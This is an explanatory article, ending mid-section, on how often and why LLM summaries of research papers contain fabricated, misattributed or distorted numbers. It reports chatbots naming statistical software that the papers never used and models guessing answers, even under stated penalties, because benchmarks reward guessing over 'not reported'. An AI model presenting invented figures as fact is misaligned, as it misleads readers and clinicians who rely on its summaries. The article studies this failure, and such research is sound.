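# Invented and misreported numbers in AI summaries of research papers

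## What counts as an invented number in a research summary

Researchers, doctors, journalists and students now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to condense a twenty-page research paper into a paragraph within seconds. The paragraph is usually readable and mostly right, but sometimes it contains a sample size or confidence interval that isn't in the paper, or attaches a figure from one row of a table to the result in another. People tend to call all of these errors "hallucination", but they have different causes and need different checks. Anyone who wants to know how common invented numbers are has to distinguish between these errors first.

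### How a model writes a summary

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. It takes the text so far (the user's request, the paper if the user has supplied one, and any of the summary already written) and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Numbers are produced the same way as words. In ordinary generation, no separate step finds the right cell in the results table and copies it. "0.78" appears in a summary because those digits were probable at that point, and digits can be probable for bad reasons, such as a garbled table or a resemblance to thousands of other papers.

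Whether a number counts as invented depends largely on what text the model has. If it has the full paper, including every table, each number in the summary can be checked against the text. If it has only the abstract, it has perhaps a dozen numbers, and a dropout rate that appears in the summary but not in the abstract came from somewhere else, even if it happens to be correct. If the user just names a paper and asks what it found, the model answers from memory of its training and has no text to check against. A model given the paper or the abstract is working *with the source*, and a model answering from memory is working *without the source*.

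Anyone counting errors therefore has to choose first which source to check against. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, compared summaries of cancer research with each paper's title and abstract. They counted any statement missing from the title and abstract as a hallucination, even if it was true. A panel of five LLMs judged the summaries, and 9.6% of the facts in AI-written summaries counted as hallucinations, against 40.6% of the facts in lay summaries by human writers. Stenzl and colleagues think the human writers had probably added background to help lay readers, so the 40.6% doesn't mean that people make up four facts in ten. The two sets of summaries also covered different papers.

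### The statistics, in a hypothetical trial

In a hypothetical trial, doctors randomly assign 1,240 patients with heart failure, all aged 65 or over and all in one country, to a new drug or a placebo, with 620 in each group. During the trial, 137 patients on the drug and 170 on the placebo are admitted to hospital at least once. The paper reports a hazard ratio of 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.97.

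The *sample size* is the number of people in the study, here 1,240. The *effect size* is how much the outcome differed between the groups, which can be expressed in several ways. In this trial, 22.1% of the drug group and 27.4% of the placebo group went into hospital, so the difference is 5.3 percentage points and the ratio of the two risks is 0.81. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, sorts such measures into differences and ratios. A difference of 0 or a ratio of 1 means that the groups did equally well.

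A *hazard ratio* compares the chance of having the event at a given moment for a patient on the drug with the chance for a patient on the placebo. A value of 0.78 means the hazard is 22% lower on the drug, under the usual simplifying assumption that the ratio stays constant throughout the trial. The hazard ratio is easy to confuse with the risk ratio, which is a different quantity but has a similar value here, 0.81.

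The *confidence interval* expresses the uncertainty around the estimate. By the strict definition in the textbook appendix *Fundamental Statistics*, if researchers repeated the study endlessly, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation hold. Most people misread it as a 95% chance that the true effect lies inside this particular interval. The interval in the hypothetical trial runs from a 38% reduction in the hazard to a 3% reduction, and a 3% reduction would hardly matter to a patient.

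The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. Many fields treat a value below 0.05 as "statistically significant". The hypothetical paper gives no p-value, but a reader can calculate one from the interval by reversing the method that Higgins and colleagues describe. The difference between the natural logarithms of the two limits, divided by 3.92, gives a standard error of 0.114. The logarithm of 0.78 is −0.248, about 2.2 standard errors below zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03.

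A number in a summary is invented only if it is absent from the paper and cannot be derived from it. The figures p = 0.03, 22.1%, 27.4% and 5.3 percentage points do not appear in the paper, but a summary could correctly include them because they can be derived from what the paper reports.

### One short summary with five faults

Here is a faulty summary of the trial, also hypothetical:

> In a trial of 620 patients with heart failure, 137 patients on the drug were hospitalized, compared with 170 on the placebo (hazard ratio 0.87). The drug also shortened hospital stays by 2.4 days.

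| In the summary | In the paper | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| hospital stays shorter by 2.4 days | no data on length of stay | fabricated number |
| a trial of 620 patients | 620 per group, 1,240 in all | misattributed number |
| hazard ratio 0.87 | 0.78 | distorted number |
| no confidence interval | 0.62 to 0.97 | omission |
| "keeps people with heart failure out of hospital" | fewer patients admitted, among over-65s in one country | overgeneralisation |

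A *fabricated number* is one that neither appears in the source nor can be derived from it. The term describes how the summary relates to the paper and does not imply intent.

A *misattributed number* is in the source but belongs to a different group, outcome, experiment or statistic. The 620 is easy to miss because a reader who searches the paper for "620" will find it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' own result files. One paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a timing of 1.57 seconds. Another presented a standard deviation as an error rate. Misattribution accounted for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers in their labelled sample, so it can be the more common problem.

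A *distorted number* is a correct number that has been altered. For example, a digit moves, a unit is dropped, or 0.78 becomes 0.7800, which implies more precision than the trial had. Changing 0.78 to 0.87 by swapping two digits shrinks the drug's apparent effect from a 22% reduction to a 13% reduction.

It can be hard to tell a distorted number from an invented one. If a paper reports 0.78 and the summary gives 0.87 under the right label, a reader can infer that the digits were swapped. If the summary gave 0.64 instead, the reader could not tell whether the number was distorted or invented. Alfaqeeh and colleagues face a similar problem when they cannot locate a value. They label it "not found" but do not treat this as proof of fabrication, since an agent may have computed the value and never saved it. With published papers, the number may be in a figure or online supplement that the model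 had but the checker did not open. *Unsupported number* is therefore the safer term for any figure that the source does not back as stated, whatever its origin.

Other classifications group these errors differently. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a study of citations that misrepresent the cited work, has a "numeric error" category for altered key values, which is close to distortion. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) has a category for made-up statistics and measurements that excludes made-up bibliographic details and made-up page or table numbers. Counts from these two categories are not interchangeable. A *non-existent reference*, which cites a publication that does not exist, is a separate error because there is no source to compare anything with.

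*Omission* is hard to define because every summary leaves things out. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. They counted missing information only if it was clinically relevant, so doctors had to judge each sentence. The missing interval in the example would probably qualify, because without it a reader cannot tell that the true benefit might be close to nothing.

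*Overgeneralisation* is a conclusion broader than the study allows, and it can occur in a summary whose numbers are all correct. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, look for three signs of it. A finding about particular participants becomes a claim about a whole category, a past-tense result moves into the present tense, or a description becomes a recommendation. The last sentence of the faulty summary has the first two. "Doctors should prescribe it" would have been the third. Peters and Chin-Yee compare summaries with the original text and do not assess whether the original's conclusions were justified, so a model that repeats an overstated abstract passes their test.

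### Errors per what?

Three of the five numbers in the faulty summary are unsupported, so the error rate per number is 60%. Two of its three sentences contain an unsupported number, so the rate per sentence is 67%. The rate per summary is 100%. A rate per paper would depend on how many summaries of each paper someone checked, because a paper with ten summaries has ten chances to count as a failure.

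*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on the task and the method of evaluation. The low end matches the figure from Asgari and colleagues, who found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences. Those sentences came from 450 notes, about 29 per note, so the same data give an average of 0.42 faulty sentences per note, which sounds much worse.

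Denominators can differ even within one study. Asgari and colleagues also give an omission rate of 3.45%, which isn't directly comparable with the 1.47% because it is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts, not of the sentences in the notes. They use the transcripts because an omitted sentence is by definition not in the note. Dividing the same 1,712 omissions by the number of sentences in the notes would give 13.2%.

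Some results don't convert into a rate. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had one annotator score a sample of AI summaries of clinical trial records from 1 to 3, where 3 means fully faithful. The average for numerical accuracy was 2.29. The share of summaries with a numerical fault could therefore be anywhere from about 36%, if every faulty one scored 1, to 71%, if every faulty one scored 2.

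Where the unit is clear, there is a simple conversion. Let *p* be the chance that any one number is wrong and *n* the count of numbers in a summary. The chance that one number is right is 1 − *p*. If errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A system that reports 98.5% of numbers correctly will still make at least one error in about one in four summaries (26%) that contain 20 numbers, because 0.985 to the power of 20 is 0.739. The chance of at least one error is 7% for a summary with five numbers and 78% for a table of a hundred.

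### Why errors come in clumps

Errors in the numbers of a single summary are not independent, because the numbers share a source, a prompt and a model. If software misreads a table so that the columns shift, every figure from that table will be wrong, and a wrong sample size will make any percentage that the model calculates from it wrong too.

If errors aren't independent, a 1.5% error rate per number only loosely limits the share of summaries that contain an error. Summaries with twenty numbers each would still average 0.3 errors, but the share with at least one error could be anywhere from 1.5%, if every number in the affected summaries is wrong, to 30%, if no summary has more than one error.

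Statisticians measure this clumping with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the numbers in a summary are either all right or all wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), on the statistics of AI safety testing, recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own error rate. Under this model, a modest ρ of 0.1 lowers the chance of at least one error in the example from 26% to about 15%.

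Clumping also makes a measured rate less certain than it looks. The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of items per cluster. If ρ is again 0.1, checking 1,000 numbers from 50 summaries gives about as much information as checking 345 independent numbers.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) measured errors in legal question-answering both per claim and per answer in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, so their results can test the formula. Their systems fetch passages of law and have a model answer from them. The models are no longer current, but that hardly matters for testing the arithmetic. For one system running GPT-5 on European data protection law, 1.5% of claims were unsupported, and answers averaged 17.9 claims. The formula predicts that 24% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim, which is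 fairly close to the measured 20.1%.

The formula does much worse for a system running the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on a national civil code. In that system's answers, 17.9% of claims lacked support, with an average of 6.1 claims per answer. The formula therefore predicts an unsupported claim in 70% of answers, but the actual figure was 45.8%. Part of the gap seems to arise because Das and colleagues gave short and long answers equal weight when averaging. Pooling all the claims gives an error rate of about 15% and a prediction of 63%, which is still far too high. The rest of the gap seems to arise because unsupported claims tended to occur in the same answers. Of the 168 answers, 77 had an unsupported claim, and 44 of those had more than one. Some questions were harder for the system than others. Unsupported claims appeared in 26% of answers to the kind of question a legal expert would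 ask and 80% of answers to the kind an ordinary citizen would ask.

The prompt can also affect how many hallucinations a model produces. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 set-ups on 25 consultations each. One set-up produced 9 hallucinations. Another, whose prompt had the model extract facts before writing the note, produced 54, so an average over all 18 would not describe either one.

Converting a rate per summary into a rate per number requires information that researchers often leave out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a safety test in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a failure, with five responses to each prompt. The failure rate per prompt is 1.2%, but the rate per response, the one a user would care about, can't be calculated because the developer never published how many of the 1,640 responses failed.

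## Why language models write numbers that the paper does not contain

Unsupported numbers have several causes, which can overlap. For example, a model that receives only half a table may guess the other half.

### The text is missing

Language models sometimes have to summarize a paper without its full text. A user may link to a paywalled paper, so the software retrieves only an abstract and a login page. The PDF may be a scan from which the software extracts only stray characters. Or the user may supply only an identifier, such as an online archive's article number. The prompt still includes a request for the sample size and main result, so the model tends to make up numbers, often plausible ones, based on what papers of that kind usually report.

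In *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, Forero and Nieminen (2026) gave four free chatbots the identifiers of five articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and asked which statistical software each article had used. Two were narrative reviews, which discuss earlier research, and had used none.

| Article | Software used | ChatGPT | Gemini | DeepSeek | Grok |
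|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative review | none | R 3.3.0, SAS 9.3 | SPSS 25.0 | R | R, SPSS |
| Narrative review | none | SAS 9.4, R 4.1.2 | SPSS 29.0 | none | none |
| Meta-analysis | OpenMeta Analyst | SPSS, R, Python, Stata, SAS | SPSS 25.0 | SPSS | SPSS |
| Clinical trial | SAS 9.4 | SPSS, SAS, Stata | SPSS 26.0 | R | none |
| Animal study | GraphPad Prism 8.0 | SPSS, SAS, Stata | GraphPad Prism 8.0 | Stata | none |

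Only three of the 20 answers are right. SPSS appears in ten and is wrong every time, but it was the most common package (37.1%) in the 1,740 articles that Forero and Nieminen later examined. The chatbots seem to have named the software that biomedical papers usually use, and several added a version number. Even Grok's correct "none" may be luck, because it gave the same answer for two articles that had used software.

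Forero and Nieminen present these five articles as a brief example, so the table doesn't give an error rate. They don't say whether the chatbots could open web pages. They had chatbots write a program for the main study that searches the full text for the names of software packages, and a person checked the results.

The problem dates from ChatGPT's first months. A journal article on AI in scientific writing included a ChatGPT summary of three real studies. *Large language models and the perils of their hallucinations* (Azamfirei, Kudchadkar and Fackler, 2023) called the summary completely fabricated. ChatGPT had no internet access then, and its training data stopped in September 2021. One of the studies, a trial of treatment for cardiac arrest published in 2022, contradicted the summary because it found no improvement in patients' neurological outcomes. Azamfirei and colleagues describe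 the output as a generic summary of "an average study with a given title". When they ran the same prompt again later, ChatGPT replied that it lacked the information.

### What the model learned in training overrides the text

Suppose a conference abstract reported 1,198 patients for the heart failure trial from the previous section, and hundreds of web pages repeated that figure before the final paper reported 1,240. A model given the final paper might still write 1,198, because training has made those digits likely to follow the trial's name.

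Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested for this kind of override with short facts instead of papers. They took 1,023 items of local Czech and Slovak knowledge and broke each into one to nine statements of the form "subject, relation, object". For most items, they made a counterfactual version by randomly swapping in other real people, places or dates, and a fictional version with made-up names. Nine open models then turned every item into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of Germany. Another model, Kimi K3, rated each output from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the input.

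In one blatant override, the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year, despite an instruction to preserve all values exactly. On average, though, counterfactual inputs scored only 0.049 points lower than true ones when Kimi was the judge. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, put the gap at 0.177, but its ratings agreed less well with human ratings. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because Kimi's ratings exceeded human ratings by 0.35 points on true inputs and by 0.16 on counterfactual ones, a difference about four times the size of the gap it measured.

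The models may have lacked the knowledge to override the texts, because Kochelka and colleagues chose obscure facts. Even the two largest models correctly sorted the inputs into true, counterfactual and fictional only 52–54% of the time, where chance would give 33%. But when the large models classed an input as counterfactual, their outputs scored 4.92, almost the same as the 4.94 for inputs they classed as true.

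Model size mattered far more. The table shows the share of outputs in which Kimi found each type of error. Each range covers the inputs that the models classed as true, fictional and counterfactual.

| Error | Two largest models | Three smallest models |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported information added | 0.6–0.7% | 3.6–12.8% |
| Fact missing | 0.3–0.5% | 7.1–9.7% |
| Right entities, wrong relation | 0.7–1.3% | 4.1–6.1% |
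| Relation reversed | 0.4–0.8% | 2.6–2.9% |
| Wrong entity added or substituted | 0.6–0.7% | 2.1–4.7% |
| Wrong language, or input copied unchanged | 0.6–0.8% | 20.6–34.6% |

Small and medium-sized models added unsupported information about twice as often or more when they had classed the input as fictional or counterfactual. These counts depend heavily on the judge. For inputs that the largest models classed as counterfactual, Kimi found unsupported information in 0.7% of outputs and DeepSeek in 10.7%.

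It isn't clear how far the result carries over to research papers. A famous trial is much better represented in training data than most Slovak local history, and a paper is much longer than nine statements, so overrides could be more common with papers. On current evidence, overrides happen but are probably not a major source of wrong numbers in large models.

### A value is tied to the wrong row, column or group

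A model that works from extracted text often receives a table as a single line instead of a grid, and has to infer from the order of the numbers which heading each one belongs to. An empty cell can make that impossible. If the heart failure paper had a table with one column for the drug and one for the placebo, the extracted text might be "Admitted 137 170 Switched treatment 41 Died 58 61". That line doesn't show whether the 41 patients who switched were on the drug or the placebo. A model that picks the wrong group misattributes the number.

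Some misattribution happens even when the layout is clean. In the experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, every statement spelled out which value belonged to which subject, but the smallest models still linked the right entities by the wrong relation in 4–6% of outputs. Average faithfulness also fell with more material, from 4.53 for items with one statement to 4.36 for items with four to nine, although one of the largest models, gpt-oss-120b, showed no decline. The results table of a clinical trial can easily hold a hundred values, many of them similar.

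Better PDF extraction would remove only some of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied research agents that worked without PDFs, and misattribution was also the main fault in those agents.

### The model calculates a value and gets it wrong

Summaries often contain figures that the paper leaves readers to calculate, such as a percentage based on two counts. In the heart failure trial, 137 of the 620 patients on the drug went into hospital, which is 22.1%. A model can choose the right calculation but write the wrong digits, such as 23.1%. It can also use the wrong total, dividing 137 by all 1,240 patients to get 11.0%. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this second error, because the division is correct.

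A model is more likely to get digits wrong when it writes a result without first writing out the working. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. One difficulty is that the word may reach the model as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

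These models date from early 2025, and a current model can calculate percentages without difficulty if it shows its working or runs a calculator. But a summary is supposed to be short, so the model may skip both. Kalai and colleagues also point out that giving a model a search engine may not help with miscalculation, because the information it needs is already in the prompt.

### Rewriting adds precision

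When a model shortens or polishes a passage, it can easily drop a word such as "roughly" before a correct number, because the sentence is still grammatical without it. This distorts the number by changing the claim, even though the digits stay the same. The loss matters more if the rewritten passage goes into notes that people later consult instead of the paper.

In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) gives an example in which an AI editor changes the description of a mineral sample's water content from "roughly 1.5 percent" by weight to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value were 1.49%, the edit would make a correct statement false.

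In a November 2026 audit, Kaliutau tested whether AI judges notice such changes. He planted one change in each of 80 short passages. Forty changed how certain a claim was ("may" to "will", for instance), 29 changed a frequency or quantity word such as "some", and 11 changed precision. Four models judged whether the altered passage kept the meaning of the original. In the first condition, the passage was otherwise identical to the original. In the second, Gemma 4 31B had reworded everything around the altered sentence. The third used the same reworded passages, with instructions to check each qualification, frequency word and causal claim. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage.

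| Judge | Change alone | Change within a rewrite | Rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Rewording the surrounding text raised the rate of false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, even though the altered sentence was identical. In one case, DeepSeek approved a passage after labeling a shift from "often" to "always" as "minor". It rejected the same passage when given the checklist.

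The audit measures how often judges miss changes that Kaliutau planted, so it doesn't show how often rewriting introduces them. The closest evidence on that comes from a review, done without knowledge of the judges' verdicts, of 24 of Gemma's rewrites. Gemma was told to keep every claim and qualification, but 20 of the 24 showed a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one. "Possible" is a broad category, and these were not specifically changes to numbers, but the result suggests that telling a model to preserve the meaning isn't enough.

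### Scoring rewards a guess over "not reported"

None of this explains why a model without the text doesn't state that the text is missing. Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, offer a two-part explanation. The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and the second concerns the tests developers use to compare finished models.

The argument about pretraining starts from an easier task than writing, namely sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half the statements are valid, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can do this sorting if one treats the statements to which it gives a high probability as "valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

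error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − *V*/*E* − δ.

Here *V* is the number of valid answers, *E* is the number of possible wrong ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is also tiny. If the birthday never appeared in training, the model cannot tell the right date from the others and gets about half of the answers wrong when sorting them into valid and invalid. Doubling that error rate gives about 1, so a model that names a date will almost always name a wrong one.

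A related result covers facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which didn't account for prompts or answers of "I don't know".

Many numbers in research papers, like many people's birthdays, presumably appear in only one document. The main result of a landmark trial is repeated in reviews, guidelines and news reports, but the dropout rate of a small trial may appear only in the original paper. This part of the theory mostly applies to models that work without the paper, since a model that has the paper doesn't need to remember the number.

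The theory does not make invented answers inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never invent an answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, also says that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

According to Kalai and colleagues, language models often guess instead of answering "I don't know" because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than it gave to a fair answer that contained an invented fact.

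*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, shows the effect in two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions.

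Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. A test might tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a deduction of *t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper says 2, which doesn't follow from its own formula, and the 2026 version has 3. A summary that copied the 2 would be faithful to the paper and still wrong.)

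Writing "not reported" in a summary is equivalent to answering "I don't know". If a test of summaries gives a point for each correct entry and nothing for a blank, a model does best by filling in a plausible value for every confidence interval. Access to sources doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess can still earn a point when a search finds nothing.

### Replies, and tests with stated penalties

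Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but not how much guessing it causes. Measuring that would require training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing the results, which they did not do. Some critics think the explanation is too shallow because a system built to produce likely text cannot establish what is true, however it is scored. This objection is somewhat persuasive for a model working from memory, but less so when the paper is in the prompt and the model only has to detect that a value is missing.

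Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but make the user's experience worse. That may be true of a general chatbot, but someone collecting trial results would surely prefer a blank to an invented confidence interval.

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test whether Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 act on a penalty for wrong answers when the prompt states one. All four declined more questions as the penalty rose, but they still answered far too many. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored worse than it would have by declining every question.

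Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even weaker responses in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They raised the penalty for a wrong answer as high as 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Their stated confidence still contained some useful information. When the researchers used GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and the correct threshold to decide which questions it should answer, its average score under high penalties improved from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 11 leading models in *Honesty over Accuracy*, and stated penalties again changed behaviour only partly.

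The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model declines to answer as much as the stakes do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) told models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the most effective one.

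Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models to separate the effect of the wording from that of the threshold. With the threshold at 0.75, the models declined to answer 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold. Moon also trained one of the models to follow stated thresholds, but it was still inconsistent with thresholds it hadn't seen in training.

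Small models answered these trivia questions from memory, so the figures don't transfer directly to summaries of a paper. They do suggest that a prompt or form should list "not reported" as an acceptable answer, but that models may then overuse it. When Moon told the models never to abstain, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so with an abstention rate of 91% they must have withheld many correct answers. A model reading a paper could likewise write "not reported" for a number that is in the text.

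## Error rates in summaries of a single paper

A model given a paper's text needs to guess less than one working from memory, but it still gets some numbers wrong. It is hard to find out how often, because most researchers who have graded AI summaries, thousands of them in total, counted all unsupported statements together or rated whole summaries on a scale. The closest figure to an error rate for numbers comes from a medical newsletter.

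### Sample sizes in a medical newsletter

In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) evaluated a newsletter of the same name that uses OpenAI's models to summarize clinical trials for doctors in general internal medicine. The newsletter gives the models only the abstracts, because most of the full articles are behind a paywall. Zorcic and colleagues tried two prompts on 96 randomly chosen abstracts. One was just "Summarize this abstract". The other listed the items to include and told the model to leave out anything the abstract didn't report. A single reviewer then marked each item as accurate or inaccurate.

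| Item | Accurate with bare prompt | Accurate with detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Trial phase | 54.5% | 97.1% |
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |

Sample size was the item that failed most often with both prompts, in 53 of the 96 summaries with the bare prompt and 14 with the detailed one. But an item had to be both present and correct to pass, so a summary of the hypothetical heart failure trial would fail whether it left out the 1,240 patients or reported 620. Most of the 53 failures were probably omissions, because the bare prompt didn't ask for the sample size, and items that are hard to leave out of any summary, such as the patients and the outcome, still scored well. The 14 failures with the detailed prompt could be of either kind, so the share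 of those summaries with a wrong sample size could be anywhere from zero to 14.6%.

Four summaries (4.2%; 95% confidence interval about 1% to 10%) contained information that wasn't in the abstract. This information wasn't necessarily numerical.

A later check separated errors from omissions. One annotator compared seven items in each of 30 summaries from September and October 2025 with the abstracts. One summary had the wrong sample size, one had the wrong primary outcome and two had the wrong comparator (the treatment the other group received).

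One wrong sample size in 30 is 3.3%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 17.2%. The upper limit is the error rate *p* at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding one error or none:

(1 − *p*)^30 + 30*p*(1 − *p*)^29 = 0.025.

The lower limit is the rate at which the chance of finding any error would be only 2.5%. So the true rate could be anywhere from one in a thousand to one in six. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% would require checking about 300 summaries and finding no errors.

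The models are also old. The newsletter started in 2023 with text-davinci-003, switched to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that October and has used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, since February 2025. A clinician reviews every summary before the newsletter goes out, but Zorcic and colleagues don't say whether the 30 summaries had been through that review. If they had, the model's error rate before review would probably be higher.

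### What an average grade can show

The study by Williams found a seemingly worse result, an average of 2.29 out of 3 for numerical accuracy, using a different kind of test. Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarize 200 trials separately for healthcare providers, patients and payers, for a total of 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. The models worked from seven fields of each trial's record on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, rather than from a paper. These fields included the number of participants and the results. Williams instructed the models to use no outside information and to acknowledge missing data.

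One annotator graded 51 of the summaries, fewer than 3% of the total, on six scales. A grade of 2 means a minor fault, such as a small omission or imprecision that wouldn't mislead anyone. A grade of 1 means a clear violation, such as a fabricated result. The averages don't reveal how many summaries got each grade, but they do set limits:

| Scale | Average grade | Share with any fault | Share with a clear violation |
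|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1.55 | 73–100% | 45–73% |
| Numerical accuracy | 2.29 | 36–71% | 0–36% |
| Statistical claims | 2.73 | 14–27% | 0–14% |

Based on the grades for numerical accuracy, a third of the summaries could contain a serious numerical error, or the faulty summaries could all have only minor imprecisions and no fabricated numbers.

The result for unsupported claims is firmer. The annotator judged that at least 45% of the summaries clearly made an unsupported claim, even though the prompts had ruled out additions. But these claims need not involve numbers. A true sentence about how a drug works would count if the record didn't mention it. Only one annotator graded the summaries, so nobody knows whether another reader would have been as strict. An entailment model, which estimates whether a text supports a statement, scored all 1,800 summaries, but its scores were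 almost unrelated to the annotator's grades for unsupported claims, so they can't replace a second annotator's grades.

### Counting every fact

A rate per fact is easier to interpret than an average grade. In the cancer summaries that Stenzl and colleagues studied, 9.6% of facts had no support in the title or abstract. That figure is an average across ten models, from GPT-4o to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and all of them are now out of date.

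The panel of five LLMs extracted 10,768 facts from 105 summaries, or about 103 per summary. A short summary can't contain that many, so the total presumably includes five overlapping lists, one from each LLM. If each summary had about 20 distinct facts, a rate of 9.6% would mean about two unsupported facts per summary.

The judges often disagreed about which facts these were, with agreement of 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human experts reviewed 631 facts and agreed about as poorly (0.43 on the same cancer summaries), so the 9.6% depends a good deal on who judges. Stenzl and colleagues, some of whom work for the drug company Pfizer or the research-software company Digital Science, don't give a separate rate for numbers.

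*SciZoom* (2026), a large collection of scientific papers for testing summarizers, gives a more favourable result. It includes AI-written lists of what each paper contributes, and two annotators checked 223 items from 50 of these lists against the papers. They rated 91.7% of the items fully supported and none unsupported. Even if the items are independent, which they probably aren't, this result is compatible with a true rate of unsupported items of up to about 1.6%.

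The annotators disagreed only over whether an item was fully or partly supported, and these disagreements were caused by numerical imprecision. *SciZoom* treats such imprecision as less serious than a factual error, but it may be the error that matters most to someone who wants to reuse the number.

Summaries by the first version of ChatGPT already showed a pattern of few outright inventions and some slightly wrong details. In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT write four-sentence summaries of 53 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The models received all or part of each abstract, without its conclusions. Six experts, one for each medical field, judged the summaries.

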